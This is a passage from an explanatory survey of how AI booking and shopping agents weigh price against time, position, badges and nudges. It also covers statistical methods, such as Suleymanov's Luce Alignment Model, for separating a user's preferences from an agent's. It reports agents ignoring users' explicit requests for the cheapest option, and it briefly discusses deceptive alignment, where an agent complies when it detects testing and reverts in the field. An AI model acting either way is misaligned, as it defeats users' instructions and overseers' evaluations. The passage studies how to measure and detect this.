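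The evidence on time is older. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, June 2025) tested six models by having them make decisions for a user who had just arrived at an appointment. Each model had to accept or refuse an offer of some money back if the user waited longer. The study tested 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000, five times each, and fitted a logit curve to find the amount at which the model would accept half the time. It repeated the test with small changes to the prompt. The table gives this amount in euros for a 60-minute wait.

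| Model | Original prompt | Model explains its reasoning first | User writes in the first person | Prompt in Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | under 0.10 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 4.41 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 3.23 | 2.49 | 10.88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 0.55 | 2.93 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 10.50 | 6.74 | 29.99 |

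If the figures for the original prompt also applied to flights, all six agents would book A over B, which happens to be right for the user who values an hour at $30. But they would also book C ($360, 10 hours) over B ($420, 7 hours), which saves the user $60 but adds three hours that the user values at $90. If the user wrote in Dutch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would book B over C.

A low price is less unreasonable here than it would be for a layover, because accepting money to wait is different from paying to save time, and the prompt described a waiting room with snacks and a user who had nothing else to do that day. The changes from one column to the next are harder to defend. Rewording the English prompt barely changed Llama 3.3 70B's answers, but in Chinese the model refused every offer up to €1,000. In one case, Cedro and colleagues changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer by altering a single space.

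Some answers don't fit any sensible value of time. Most of the models were reluctant to take money for a wait of zero minutes in at least one scenario, and when asked why, they often replied that the offer looked suspicious. DeepSeek V3 tended to refuse round sums such as €10 and €100 in the waiting scenario. Both patterns became rarer when the models explained their reasoning before choosing, but their choices also became noisier.

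*Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, September 2025) put GPT-4o in the traveller's place instead of asking it to act for someone. The prompt described a driver's wage, age, sex, education and reason for travelling, and GPT-4o ranked 13 routes that differed in price, duration and whether there were trucks on the road. It valued an hour at $7.92 on average. An earlier study that gave people the same routes found values between $6.02 and $10.56, adjusted for inflation.

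That agreement may depend largely on the options offered. When Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with higher prices for the same routes, the value of time rose too. Their regression results imply the following figures for a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business.

| Average price of an hour saved, on the menu | GPT-4o's implied value of time |
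|---|---|
| $6.60 | $8 |
| $9.70 | $11 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $38.80 | $34 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

A traveller with a fixed value of time would have the same figure in every row. Prices in the last row are five times those in the second, so a traveller who ranked the routes the same way at both price levels would have a figure five times as high. GPT-4o's figure is nearly four times as high, so it behaves much more like the second traveller than the first. Yan and colleagues point out that estimates for people also rise with the prices on the menu, and count this as a similarity. It would be a weakness in an agent that buys tickets, because an airline could make the agent pay more per hour saved by charging more for all its faster flights.

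GPT-4o's choices also depended less on the driver's income than people's choices do. On the original menu, raising the wage from $15 to $50 an hour raised the value of time only from $6.74 to $8.77. An agent with this default would value rich and poor users' time similarly, even if it were given their incomes.

### Position, badges and nudges

The models that always took the first hotel were small, but an option's position also affects what larger models choose. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. In August 2025, they had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shop for someone with no particular requirements, about 500 times in each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. The shop shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, number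 of reviews and badges.

Dividing a position's weight by the size of the price weight shows how much of a price increase the position can offset. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row had a weight of 1.224 and the logarithm of the price had a weight of −1.623. The ratio of their sizes is 0.754, and its exponential is 2.13, so a product in the top row could cost 2.13 times as much as the same product in the bottom row and be equally attractive. If that were true of flights, a $425 ticket in the top row would be as attractive as an identical $200 ticket in the bottom row. The top row offset a 91% higher price for GPT-4.1 but only a 17% higher price for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

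The models also favoured different columns, with GPT-4.1 choosing more often from the first and Claude Sonnet 4 from the middle two. Position still mattered when the models received a plain text list with no images, so the effect doesn't come from how they read a screenshot. An "Overall Pick" badge offset a price increase of between 65% and 138%, while a "Sponsored" label made the models slightly less likely to choose a product.

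*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, September 2025) compared 17 models with people. Each agent looked at two products in separate browser tabs and put one in the cart. Sometimes the page included a *nudge*, a detail meant to steer the choice without removing any options, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same pairs. The table shows how much each feature changed a product's chance of being picked, in percentage points.

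| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

Chance could explain all the human effects except the nudge. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more sensitive than people to these features. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures are averages over 30 people whose tastes may cancel out, while each model's figures come from that one model making the same kind of decision many times. A person who always buys the cheaper product and one who always buys the more expensive product would together show no price effect.

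Price mattered much more when the two products had the same rating. The effect of a lower price on GPT-5's choices rose from 24.5 to 75.5 points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it reached 93.2. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the models choose by rating first and use price to break ties.

### What changes when the user mentions money

A user can try to override the default by telling the agent how much price matters. Allouah and colleagues tested this by adding to the prompt that the user was price sensitive and that the agent should ignore position. Claude Sonnet 4's price weight went from −1.74 to −5.64, and GPT-4.1's from −1.59 to −9.24. With the original prompt, a 10% price cut raised the odds of a purchase by about 20% for both models. With the new prompt, the same cut raised the odds by 81% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 165% for GPT-4.1.

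Position also mattered much less relative to price. Being in the top row now offset a price increase of about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for GPT-4.1. On its own, the instruction to ignore position had made no clear difference to either model.

"Price sensitive" doesn't specify a degree, so each model in effect uses its own number, and some of these are extreme. When Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, whatever else was on offer. When they described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, the model's choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562 a night, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The calculation divides by the weight placed on price, so such a large figure shows only that this weight was close to zero.

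Cherep and colleagues found something similar in six models. A sentence about the user's tight budget acted like a switch, after which price dominated the models' choices and everything else had much less influence. An agent that worked this way might put our traveller on a flight five hours longer to save them $10.

The wording can even push the trade-off the other way. When Kireyev asked six models to book for a "value-conscious" client, all six put more value on quality. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the value of a review point rose from $212 to $427. The models may have treated the phrase as a request for a good hotel at a fair price, but many users who say it probably want to spend less.

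### Preferences or artefacts of the format

Some evidence suggests these defaults are stable enough to call preferences. When Cherep and colleagues gave both products the same rating and price, the originally cheaper products lost their advantage, so the models had been responding to the price itself. Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment in late September 2025 and got nearly the same weights for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 as in August. In PriceBench, the models that paid most for quality under one prompt format also tended to pay most under the others.

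Kireyev also used the weights from the two-hotel tasks to predict choices among five hotels. The predictions were right 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The 42% was for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that mostly followed list position, so accuracy above chance is weaker support for the weights than it seems.

The dollar amounts are much less stable than the rankings. Phi-4 Mini's value for a review point fell from $1,020 to $147 when it reasoned before answering. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of the hotel club, its value to Llama 3.3 70B fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. They suggest that sellers could manipulate agents by writing longer descriptions. Some of that fall is reasonable, though, because the shorter description omitted the club's breakfast and evening cocktails.

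The size of a price difference may not matter to the models at all. An agent might always book the shorter flight and compare prices only when the durations are equal. It would then pay $1,200 to save three hours as readily as $120. If an analyst fitted price and time weights to its bookings, the estimated value of time would depend on how expensive the fast flights were, and it would stop predicting the agent's choices as soon as fares rose. Cherep and colleagues found some support for this possibility, since even doubling the price of one product had only a modest effect on most models' choices.

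Other results suggest that some models do respond to the size of a price difference. Allouah and colleagues showed models several identical products, one of them slightly cheaper, and the models chose the cheaper one more often as the discount grew. In PriceBench, a room's appeal to GPT-5.4 fell fairly steadily as its price rose, while a few smaller models hardly reacted until the price passed about $200. Some models probably weigh the amounts and others follow a rule of thumb, so a researcher should check which an agent does before dividing one weight by another to estimate a trade-off.

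On balance, GPT-5.4 seems to favour low prices more than GPT-5.4 Nano does. Any dollar value of an hour implied by a model's choices should be reported with the prompt and menu used, since GPT-4o's figure ranges from €2.49 to about $43 in the studies above. Anyone who wants to know what a booking agent will do for the traveller to Washington should therefore test it on flights, in the format it will use, varying price and duration separately and showing each menu in more than one order.

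They should also test the current model. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested only on hotel choices, and newer models have since come out. An update can change an agent's defaults without warning the user. Allouah and colleagues began with a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which slightly favoured the bottom row of the page. The official release that replaced it favoured the top row, and the best-selling product changed in several categories. If a user's agent went through such an update, the change in its bookings could be mistaken for a change in the user's tastes.

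## Separating the user's preferences from the agent's in delegated choices

An agent may act on what it knows about the user for some bookings and fall back on its own default for others, so its record mixes the two. Suppose the agent's own value of time is $60 an hour (a price weight of 0.02 and a time weight of 1.2) and it follows the user for half of its bookings. When it follows the user, it takes flight A over flight B 64.6% of the time, as the user would. When it follows its own weights, B is better by 1.2 units of utility, so it takes A only 23.1% of the time. Over a long record, it books A 43.9% of the time.

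An analyst who attributes all these bookings to the user, and knows that the price weight is 0.02, will infer a value of time of about $44 an hour. (The log-odds of A are −0.247, so the time weight is (2.4 + 0.247) ÷ 3, or 0.882.) The true figure is $30. The two figures fall on either side of the $40 break-even, so the error changes which flight the agent should book. Adding the second menu, flight C against flight B, lets the analyst estimate both weights, but the result is still too high. The estimates are 0.017 for price and 0.766 for time, or about $45 an hour.

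The error grows if the agent learns from its own bookings. Suppose it adopts the $44 as the user's value of time, then makes another long series of bookings, half using that figure and half using its own value of time. A new estimate based on those bookings would be even further from the user's actual value.

| Record | Share of A | Inferred value of time |
|---|---|---|
| User's own choices | 64.6% | $30 |
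| Agent, round 1 | 43.9% | $44 |
| Agent, round 2 | 33.5% | $51 |
| Agent, round 3 | 28.3% | $55 |
| Agent, round 4 | 25.7% | $58 |

Each round halves the distance between the share of A and the agent's own 23.1%, so the estimate approaches $60. If the agent follows the user 90% of the time, the estimate still approaches $60, but more slowly, passing $40 in the fifth round. Only new evidence from the user would slow this drift. Longer records would not help, because these figures already assume that the analyst knows the exact percentages.

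The arithmetic doesn't require the $60 to be a preference in any rich sense. *Et Tu, Brute?* measures how agents depart from requests without assuming that they have intentions or even a utility function. The $60 can likewise be a summary of what the agent books when it isn't going by the user's preferences. It might be the agent's guess about a user who, as Ellis and Huang suggest, never managed to say what they wanted.

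### The Luce Alignment Model

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks when an analyst can take such a mixture apart. The *Luce Alignment Model* gives every option *x* two positive numbers, *u*(*x*) for its appeal to the user and *v*(*x*) for its appeal to the agent. Under the Luce rule, a chooser picks *x* from a menu *S* with probability *u*(*x*) ÷ *u*(*S*), where *u*(*S*) is the total for all the options on the menu. This is the logit rule in different notation, with *u*(*x*) equal to the exponential of the utility used so far. The agent's record is a weighted average of two such rules:

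share of *x* in the agent's choices from *S* = α × *u*(*x*) ÷ *u*(*S*) + (1 − α) × *v*(*x*) ÷ *v*(*S*)

The weight α is the agent's *compliance*, the probability that it follows the user's preferences rather than its own. Suleymanov distinguishes compliance from *alignment*, which is how similar *u* and *v* are. An agent does little harm if it nearly always complies or if its tastes match the user's, even when the other condition fails.

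The model works because a mixture behaves differently from a single Luce chooser when the menu changes. For a single chooser, the ratio of A's probability to B's is *u*(A) ÷ *u*(B) whatever else is on the menu. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose the site adds flight D, which costs $520 and takes 5 hours.

| Menu | Following the user | Following its own weights | Record, half of each |
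|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 64.6%, 35.4% | 23.1%, 76.9% | 43.9%, 56.1% |
| A, B, D | 55.7%, 30.6%, 13.7% | 10.8%, 35.8%, 53.4% | 33.2%, 33.2%, 33.6% |

The user chooses A 1.82 times as often as B from both menus, and the agent's own weights give a ratio of 0.30 on both. In the combined record, adding D raises the ratio from 0.78 to 1.00. D is attractive at $60 an hour, so the agent books it more than half the time when following its own weights. Most of the remaining bookings of A and B come from occasions when the agent followed the user, who chooses A more often. Suleymanov proves that the ratio stays constant across all menus only if the agent always complies, never complies, or has the same preferences as the user.

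### When the analyst also sees the user's own choices

Suleymanov calls this the laboratory setting. The analyst compares two menus, *S* and *T*, that both contain options *x* and *y*. Write *r* for shares in the agent's record and *h* for shares in the user's own choices. The *own instability* of the agent's record is

*r*(*x*,*S*) × *r*(*y*,*T*) − *r*(*y*,*S*) × *r*(*x*,*T*)

This is zero if the ratio of *x* to *y* is the same in both menus. The *composite instability* makes the same comparison between the agent's choices in one menu and the user's in the other, both ways round, and adds the results:

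*r*(*x*,*S*) × *h*(*y*,*T*) − *r*(*y*,*S*) × *h*(*x*,*T*) + *h*(*x*,*S*) × *r*(*y*,*T*) − *h*(*y*,*S*) × *r*(*x*,*T*)

Compliance, α, equals the own instability divided by the composite instability. This follows from substituting the mixture equation into both. The user's choices have no instability of their own, and neither do the choices the agent makes on its own preferences, so only the terms that combine the two remain. The own instability is therefore α(1 − α) times the composite instability between the user and the agent's own preferences, and the denominator is (1 − α) times the same quantity, so their ratio is α.

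Suleymanov's example has three options. The analyst observes the second and third columns and has to work out the last.

| Menu | Agent's record | User's own choices | Agent's own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y*, *z* | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| *x*, *y* | 7/15, 8/15 | 3/5, 2/5 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| *x*, *z* | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| *y*, *z* | 8/15, 7/15 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/5, 3/5 |

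1. The user's choices give *u* = (1, 2/3, 1/3), after setting *u*(*x*) to 1.
2. For *x* and *y* on the top two menus, the own instability is 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15, or 1/45.
3. The composite instability is 2/15 − 3/15 + 4/15 − 7/45, or 2/45.
4. Compliance is therefore one half.
5. Subtracting half of the user's share from the agent's share and dividing by one half gives the last column, and so *v* = (1, 2, 3).

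The agent's own ranking is the reverse of the user's. Someone who looked only at the largest menu would have thought the agent was indifferent. The pair *x* and *z* would not have worked for step 2, because the agent chooses them equally often from both menus and the instability is zero.

The same steps work for flights A, B and D. Own instability is 0.041 and composite instability is 0.082, so the ratio is again one half. Removing the user's part leaves the agent's own shares, which imply a price weight of 0.02 and a time weight of 1.2.

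An analyst who has enough of the user's own choices to do this could have estimated the $30 from them directly. The laboratory is useful for measuring the agent, which may make hundreds of bookings after the user has stopped choosing in person. If compliance and the agent's own weights stay the same, the analyst can correct the later record. Subtracting half of 23.1% from 43.9% and dividing by one half gives 64.6%, which corresponds to $30 an hour. However, the correction is sensitive to errors in both inputs. The user's value of time would come out at about $38 if the agent's were measured as $50 instead of $60, or if the analyst put compliance at 70% instead of 50%.

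If the agent and the user choose identically, the analyst can't tell whether the agent is fully complying with the user's preferences or has the same preferences itself. A change in the user's preferences would reveal the difference. Suppose the user starts travelling with a small child and an hour becomes worth $50 to them. A compliant agent that learned of the change would switch to flight B, while an agent that only shared the user's old preference would keep booking flight A.

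### When only the agent's choices are on record

In Suleymanov's field setting, the analyst has only a log of delegated choices. Swapping the user and the agent and replacing α with 1 − α leaves the mixture equation unchanged. Suppose one user values time at $30 and has an agent that values it at $60 and complies one quarter of the time. Another user values time at $60 and has an agent that values it at $30 and complies three quarters of the time. Their records are identical, even though the agent should book A for one user and B for the other.

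Everything except the labels can be recovered if there are at least four options and the ratios vary across menus. Suleymanov shows that *u*, *v* and α are then *generically* identified, meaning in all but a negligible share of possible cases. The analyst first sets *u* and *v* to 1 for one option, *x*. To find their values for another option, *y*, the analyst needs the agent's shares from four menus: *x* and *y* alone, with *z* added, with *t* added, and with both added.

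Any guess at *u*(*y*) implies a ratio in which the user would choose *x* and *y*. If the guess is right, departures from that ratio come entirely from the agent's own preferences. These departures shrink as the menu's total appeal to the agent grows, because more of the agent's choices then go to *z* and *t*. The reciprocals of the departures are therefore proportional to these totals. The total for all four options plus the total for *x* and *y* equals the sum of the totals for the two three-option menus. A correct guess must satisfy this condition, which becomes a cubic equation in *u*(*y*). By symmetry, *v*(*y*) also solves it.

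A cubic equation can have three solutions, so one may be spurious. In Suleymanov's four-option example, the true values of *y* are 2 for the user and 0.8 for the agent, and compliance is 0.75. The equation gives 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. Pairing 2 with 0.8 implies a compliance of 0.75 or 0.25, pairing 2 with 1.34 implies about 0.41 or 0.59, and the remaining pair implies an impossible negative number. For option *z*, the possible compliance values are 0.75 or 0.25 and about 0.06 or 0.94. Only 0.75 or 0.25 fits both options, which rules out the spurious solutions. Because compliance must be the same for both options, we can also tell which value of *y* belongs with which value of *z*.

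That last step fails when compliance is exactly one half, as in the flight example, because α and 1 − α are then equal. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, reports a proof by Chierichetti and colleagues that choices from menus of two and three options always identify the two components of a half-and-half mixture, though not which is which, provided the analyst knows that the mixture is half and half. With only three options in total, unequal mixtures can remain unidentified even when the analyst knows the proportions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, found that two-option menus generically suffice if there are at least five options in total, and three-option menus if there are at least four.

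These results assume that the analyst knows every choice probability exactly. In the flight example, A makes up 43.9% of the bookings of A or B from the smaller menu and 50.0% from the larger one. The analyst would need roughly 500 such bookings from each menu for that gap to reach two standard errors, and many more to estimate *u* and *v*. The number of choices needed by Tang's algorithm for unequal mixtures grows with the cube of the number of options. A researcher can run an agent that many times in a test, but no traveller books that many flights. Pooling many travellers' bookings would supply enough data, but the analyst could then no longer assume that there is only one *u*.

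Even a perfect record of choices doesn't show which of the two recovered preferences is the user's and which is the agent's, so an analyst needs another way to tell them apart. One option is to assume that the agent complies more than half the time, which is plausible for a commercial product but has not been established. It is better to measure the agent's default in a separate test and see which recovered preference matches it. A few choices made by the user directly would also help. If the two candidate values are $30 and $60, a user with the $30 value is 2.8 times as likely to choose A over B. Three such choices would raise the probability that the user's value is $30 from 50% to about 96%.

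Suleymanov also proposes comparing an agent's compliance in the laboratory with its compliance in the field. An agent might comply in the laboratory, where it could detect that researchers were watching, and revert to its own preferences in the field, a pattern AI researchers call *deceptive alignment*. If the laboratory estimate of compliance were 0.9 and the field estimate could be either 0.9 or 0.1, researchers could use the preferences recovered in the laboratory to tell which field figure was right. A drop in compliance would not prove deception, since real requests tend to be less clear than laboratory ones, and an agent may comply less simply because it knows less about what the user wants.

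### Compliance that changes with the request

The Luce Alignment Model uses one compliance figure for every booking, but *Et Tu, Brute?* gives good reason to doubt that one figure fits them all. The paper tested 13 models on the same 200 flights between Denver and Chicago and let them look up an invented user's finances or read the user's email. When the user asked for the cheapest option, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $198 when the request was neutral.

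A wealthy user who says nothing about price may well want a better seat, so the $198 isn't clearly a failure to comply. The $208 gap is clearly a failure, because the users had asked for the cheapest flight in the same words. A price limit in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This evidence suggests that compliance depends on how the request is worded and who the agent thinks is asking. It can also depend on how much the agent has read: Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could read the whole inbox.

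In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested five models on a different problem, choosing how many hours a person should work. Each option came with a score for how well it served that person. When told only to serve the person, the models always picked the highest-scoring option. The researchers then added a conflicting objective. Claude mostly kept to the highest score, GLM mostly moved to lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly moved to higher ones, and Qwen moved in both directions. The upward moves by GPT-mini and Qwen were concentrated among people on low incomes. Because the researchers' instructions created the conflict, the experiment doesn't show what the models would prefer unprompted. It does show that how far a model departs from the highest-scoring option, and in which direction, can vary from person to person.

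How much this matters depends on whether compliance varies with the menu. Suppose an agent complies 80% of the time on work trips and 20% on holidays. If the user's preferences are the same for both kinds of trip, and each menu appears equally often in both, the record looks the same as it would under a constant 50% compliance, and the analyst recovers the right *u* and *v*. But if the agent complies 90% of the time when it sees two flights and 50% when it sees three, the laboratory formula, applied to flights A, B and D, gives an impossible compliance of about 114%.

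Under the Luce Alignment Model, every usable pair of options and menus must give the same value for compliance, and that value must lie between zero and one. A value outside this range is a sign that the model may not fit. Suleymanov proves that the model fits exactly when these two requirements and three others hold. An analyst with the user's own choices and a varied set of menus can therefore test the assumption of fixed compliance before relying on it.

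### Agents that almost never vary

The model also requires some randomness, since every option must have a positive chance of being chosen. Kireyev ran the hotel-booking models at temperature zero, which makes a language model give its most likely answer each time. If an agent always books B from one menu and D from another, the share of A is zero in both menus and the instability is also zero, so the formula cannot be used to estimate compliance.

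Suppose instead that the agent still follows the user's preferences on a random half of its bookings and its own on the rest, but always chooses the best flight according to the preferences it is following. If the faster flight saves three hours, the booking record shows a simple pattern.

| Extra cost per hour saved | Share of bookings that go to the slower flight |
|---|---|
| Under $30 | 0% |
| $30 to $60 | 50% |
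| Over $60 | 100% |

The two jumps reveal both values of time, and the height of the first reveals compliance. Careless choices would have blurred the jumps. Both values can therefore be recovered when agents are deterministic, as long as the menus include many break-even values, but the jumps don't show which value is the user's and which is the agent's. *Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2016) studies this kind of mixture and gives a property that helps to recognise it. If an option has the same share on two menus, it has the same share when the menus are combined. Here A gets 50% against B and 50% against D, so it should still get 50% against both together. In the logit version, its share against both was 33%.

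In the published version, Manzini and Mariotti also let the proportions of the mixture depend on the menu. This allows for the *attraction effect*, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Listing flight C ($360, 10 hours) beside A might make A more popular, because A takes just as long and costs $60 less. With fixed compliance and two Luce choosers, a new flight can only reduce the other flights' shares, so that model can't describe an agent that books A more often once C is listed.

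A mixture of one consistent chooser and one erratic one is easier to separate. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, combine a part that always picks the best option with a part that follows the Luce rule, choosing each option with probability proportional to a number assigned to it. The two parts represent the deliberate and intuitive sides of one person's mind, but the mathematics also applies to a user and an agent. They prove that choices from menus of two and three options determine the proportions of the mixture, the consistent part's ranking and the erratic part's Luce numbers. The two parts can't be swapped because they behave differently.

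The analyst still has to decide whether the consistent or the erratic part of the choices reflects the user's preferences. The consistent part could be the user's, since an agent that knew the user's value of time was $30 would apply it consistently, and the erratic part could come from the agent's own errors. The analyst therefore can't attribute the consistent part to the agent just because software seems more consistent than people. For the consistent part, Masatlioglu and Vu recover only an order of preference, which narrows the range of possible values of time but doesn't identify a single value.

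Whether a choice follows the user's preferences or the agent's may also not be random. A deterministic agent given the same menu and instructions will book the same flight every time, so it can't follow the user's preferences in a random half of identical bookings. Whether it follows them must depend on some detail of the request, such as the order of the list or the wording of an email. A researcher can vary these details deliberately and treat the results as shares, but α then describes that set of requests and may be quite different for the requests a real user makes.

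### Which menus the analyst needs

All of these methods need the same options to appear in different combinations, but agents choose from whatever the airlines are selling that day. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) explains the difficulty with three options, which can be ranked in six ways. Only the menu of *x* and *y* can distinguish people who rank *z* first and *x* second from those who rank *z* first and *y* second, because both groups choose *z* from any menu that includes it. Similarly, an agent that always books D when it can may prefer A to B or B to A, and we can't tell which from a log in which D never sells out.

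Using one weight for price and one for hours reduces the need for the same flights to recur. Each party then has two weights, so with compliance there are five numbers to estimate, whichever flights appear. The menus must still vary in ways that distinguish the mixture of user and agent from a single chooser. In the flight example, a single chooser with a price weight of 0.017 and a time weight of 0.766 closely matches the mixture. When the fast flight saves three hours, this chooser's share of slow flights is within one percentage point of the mixture's for any price difference from zero to $360. An analyst with thousands of such bookings might see nothing wrong with the $45-an-hour estimate.

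Varying the hours saved distinguishes the mixture from the imaginary chooser. If the fast flight saves six hours and costs $180 more, the user is indifferent between the flights, while an agent following its own weights almost always chooses the fast one. The mixture takes the slow flight 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the imaginary chooser. Adding a third flight, as D did, also works. A test set made only of pairs with similar time savings would be poor at detecting an agent's own preferences, however many pairs it contained.

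### Agents that misread the menu

So far we have assumed that the agent knows which flights are on offer. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the agent turns the real menu into an interpreted one, which may leave out real options or include options that don't exist, and then picks its favourite from it. The analyst sees the real menu and the choice. There is no randomness and the user plays no part, so the only question is whether the analyst can recover the agent's preferences.

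The answer depends on how systematically the agent misreads menus. Kops and Tsakas begin by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that adding options to the real menu never removes any from the menu as the agent interprets it. Suppose the agent books A from a menu of A and B, then books D once D is added. It must have noticed A the first time, so by monotonicity it also noticed A when it chose D, and it therefore prefers D to A. The analyst can't conclude that it prefers A to B, because the agent may have overlooked B. A record of choices is consistent with monotonicity as long as the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle, but these inferences usually leave part of the agent's ranking undetermined. In one of their three-option examples, the choices show that the agent prefers *x* to *y*, but *z* could rank first, second or last. An agent could therefore choose what the user wants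 from every menu seen so far and still have different preferences from the user's.

*Double monotonicity* adds the converse requirement that if one interpreted menu contains another, the first real menu must also contain the second. Kops and Tsakas prove that the agent's only possible mistake is then a consistent relabelling, in which it always mistakes one option for the same other option. The analyst can recover the relabelling by offering the options one at a time, and the preferences from the remaining choices.

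The agent's choices may still be useless to the user. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to D, but reads A as B, B as D and D as A, as if a fault in the page had shifted every row by one. Asked to choose between B and D, it sees D and A and books A, which isn't on the menu. A further condition, that interpreting an already interpreted menu changes nothing, rules this out. If double monotonicity also holds, the agent reads every menu correctly and its choices satisfy the ordinary economic test of rationality: if it ever chooses A when B is available, it never chooses B when A is available.

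Kops and Tsakas show that checking only whether the agent always books a flight from the list reveals nothing about its preferences, because an agent that books A may have considered only A. Adding monotonicity to the check restores full identification, but monotonicity is a stronger assumption about software than it looks. Kireyev's models that always took the first hotel violate it, since a new hotel at the top of the list displaces the old one from consideration. An agent that reads only the first ten results would also violate it. If a site lists D first, then A, then B, an agent that takes the top flight will book A from the shorter menu and D from the longer one. An analyst who assumed monotonicity would conclude that the agent prefers D to A.

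An analyst can also mistake an agent's misreading for disobedience. Suppose an agent follows the user who values time at $30 an hour on every booking, but half the time flight A fails to load and it books B, the only flight it sees. It will book A 32% of the time. An analyst who assumed the agent always complied would infer that the user's time was worth about $52 an hour. One who knew from earlier tests that the agent's own value of time was $60 an hour would attribute the bookings to disobedience and estimate the agent's compliance at 22%. Kops and Tsakas suggest extending their model to random choice, which an analyst would need to estimate misreading and compliance together. Until then, it makes sense to confirm that the agent saw flight A before asking why it didn't book it.

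## Asking the user, watching the user, or both

An agent can avoid separating two sets of preferences by getting its evidence directly from the user. It can watch the user make a few choices, read a description of what they want, or ask them questions. All of these take the user's time, so it matters how much each one reveals.

### Thirteen choices or one written prompt

Ellis and Huang compared people's choices with their written instructions in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as $10 for certain or an 80% chance of $14. They then spent at least a minute writing a prompt that told an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

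One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's first 13 choices, another received only the prompt that person had written, and both predicted the person's new choices. People had a reason to write a good prompt because their bonus could depend on a lottery the agent picked for them.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
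| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The agent scored 65% with no information. The choices raised that by nine percentage points and the prompt by six. The three-point difference is small, less than half a question out of 13, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the prompt. Two easy choices were less useful, probably because nearly everyone makes them the same way.

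The prompts fell short mainly because of what people wrote in them. Claude's descriptions worked about as well as the choices, so text can convey the information. They were also much longer than people's prompts, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239. GPT-5.4's descriptions were less useful than Claude's. They led to 71% correct predictions, no better than people's own prompts, but GPT-5.4 got 74% right using Claude's descriptions.

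Choices had the largest advantage over prompts for people whose preferences are hard to summarise. Someone might take a certain $10 over an 80% chance of $14, but prefer a 20% chance of $14 to a 25% chance of $10. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so under standard economic theory the preference should stay the same. The first 13 choices could reveal up to four such reversals. For people with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the prompt agent's score by 4.1 points and the choice-based agent's by 2.6. People with more reversals may have had more to explain. But if the reversals are mistakes, a prompt could be closer to what the person would want on reflection.

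Choices worked better for 46% of people and the prompt for 28%, with a tie for the rest. When one agent was better and people had to pick which would act for them, only 56% picked the better one, which is not statistically different from chance. An agent therefore can't rely on users to know whether they should describe their preferences or show them through their choices.

When the prompt conflicted with the user's past choices, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The two models might therefore book different flights for a traveller who asks for the cheapest one but whose past choices imply that they value their time at $30 an hour.

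The lottery results may not carry over to trade-offs between price and time. A user who knows their value of time can state it as a single number, whereas an attitude to risk is harder to put into a rule. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, which favours the agent that had seen the old choices. A prompt might do better when the user goes somewhere new.

### What a description leaves out

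Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, tested descriptions of people's preferences on real flight listings, and on headphones and exam timetables. For each task, one person described what they wanted and then ranked their favourite options. Other people read the description and chose from the same list. Many picked something the first person hadn't ranked. There were only four attempts per task, but they suggest that a description can be ambiguous even to a careful human reader.

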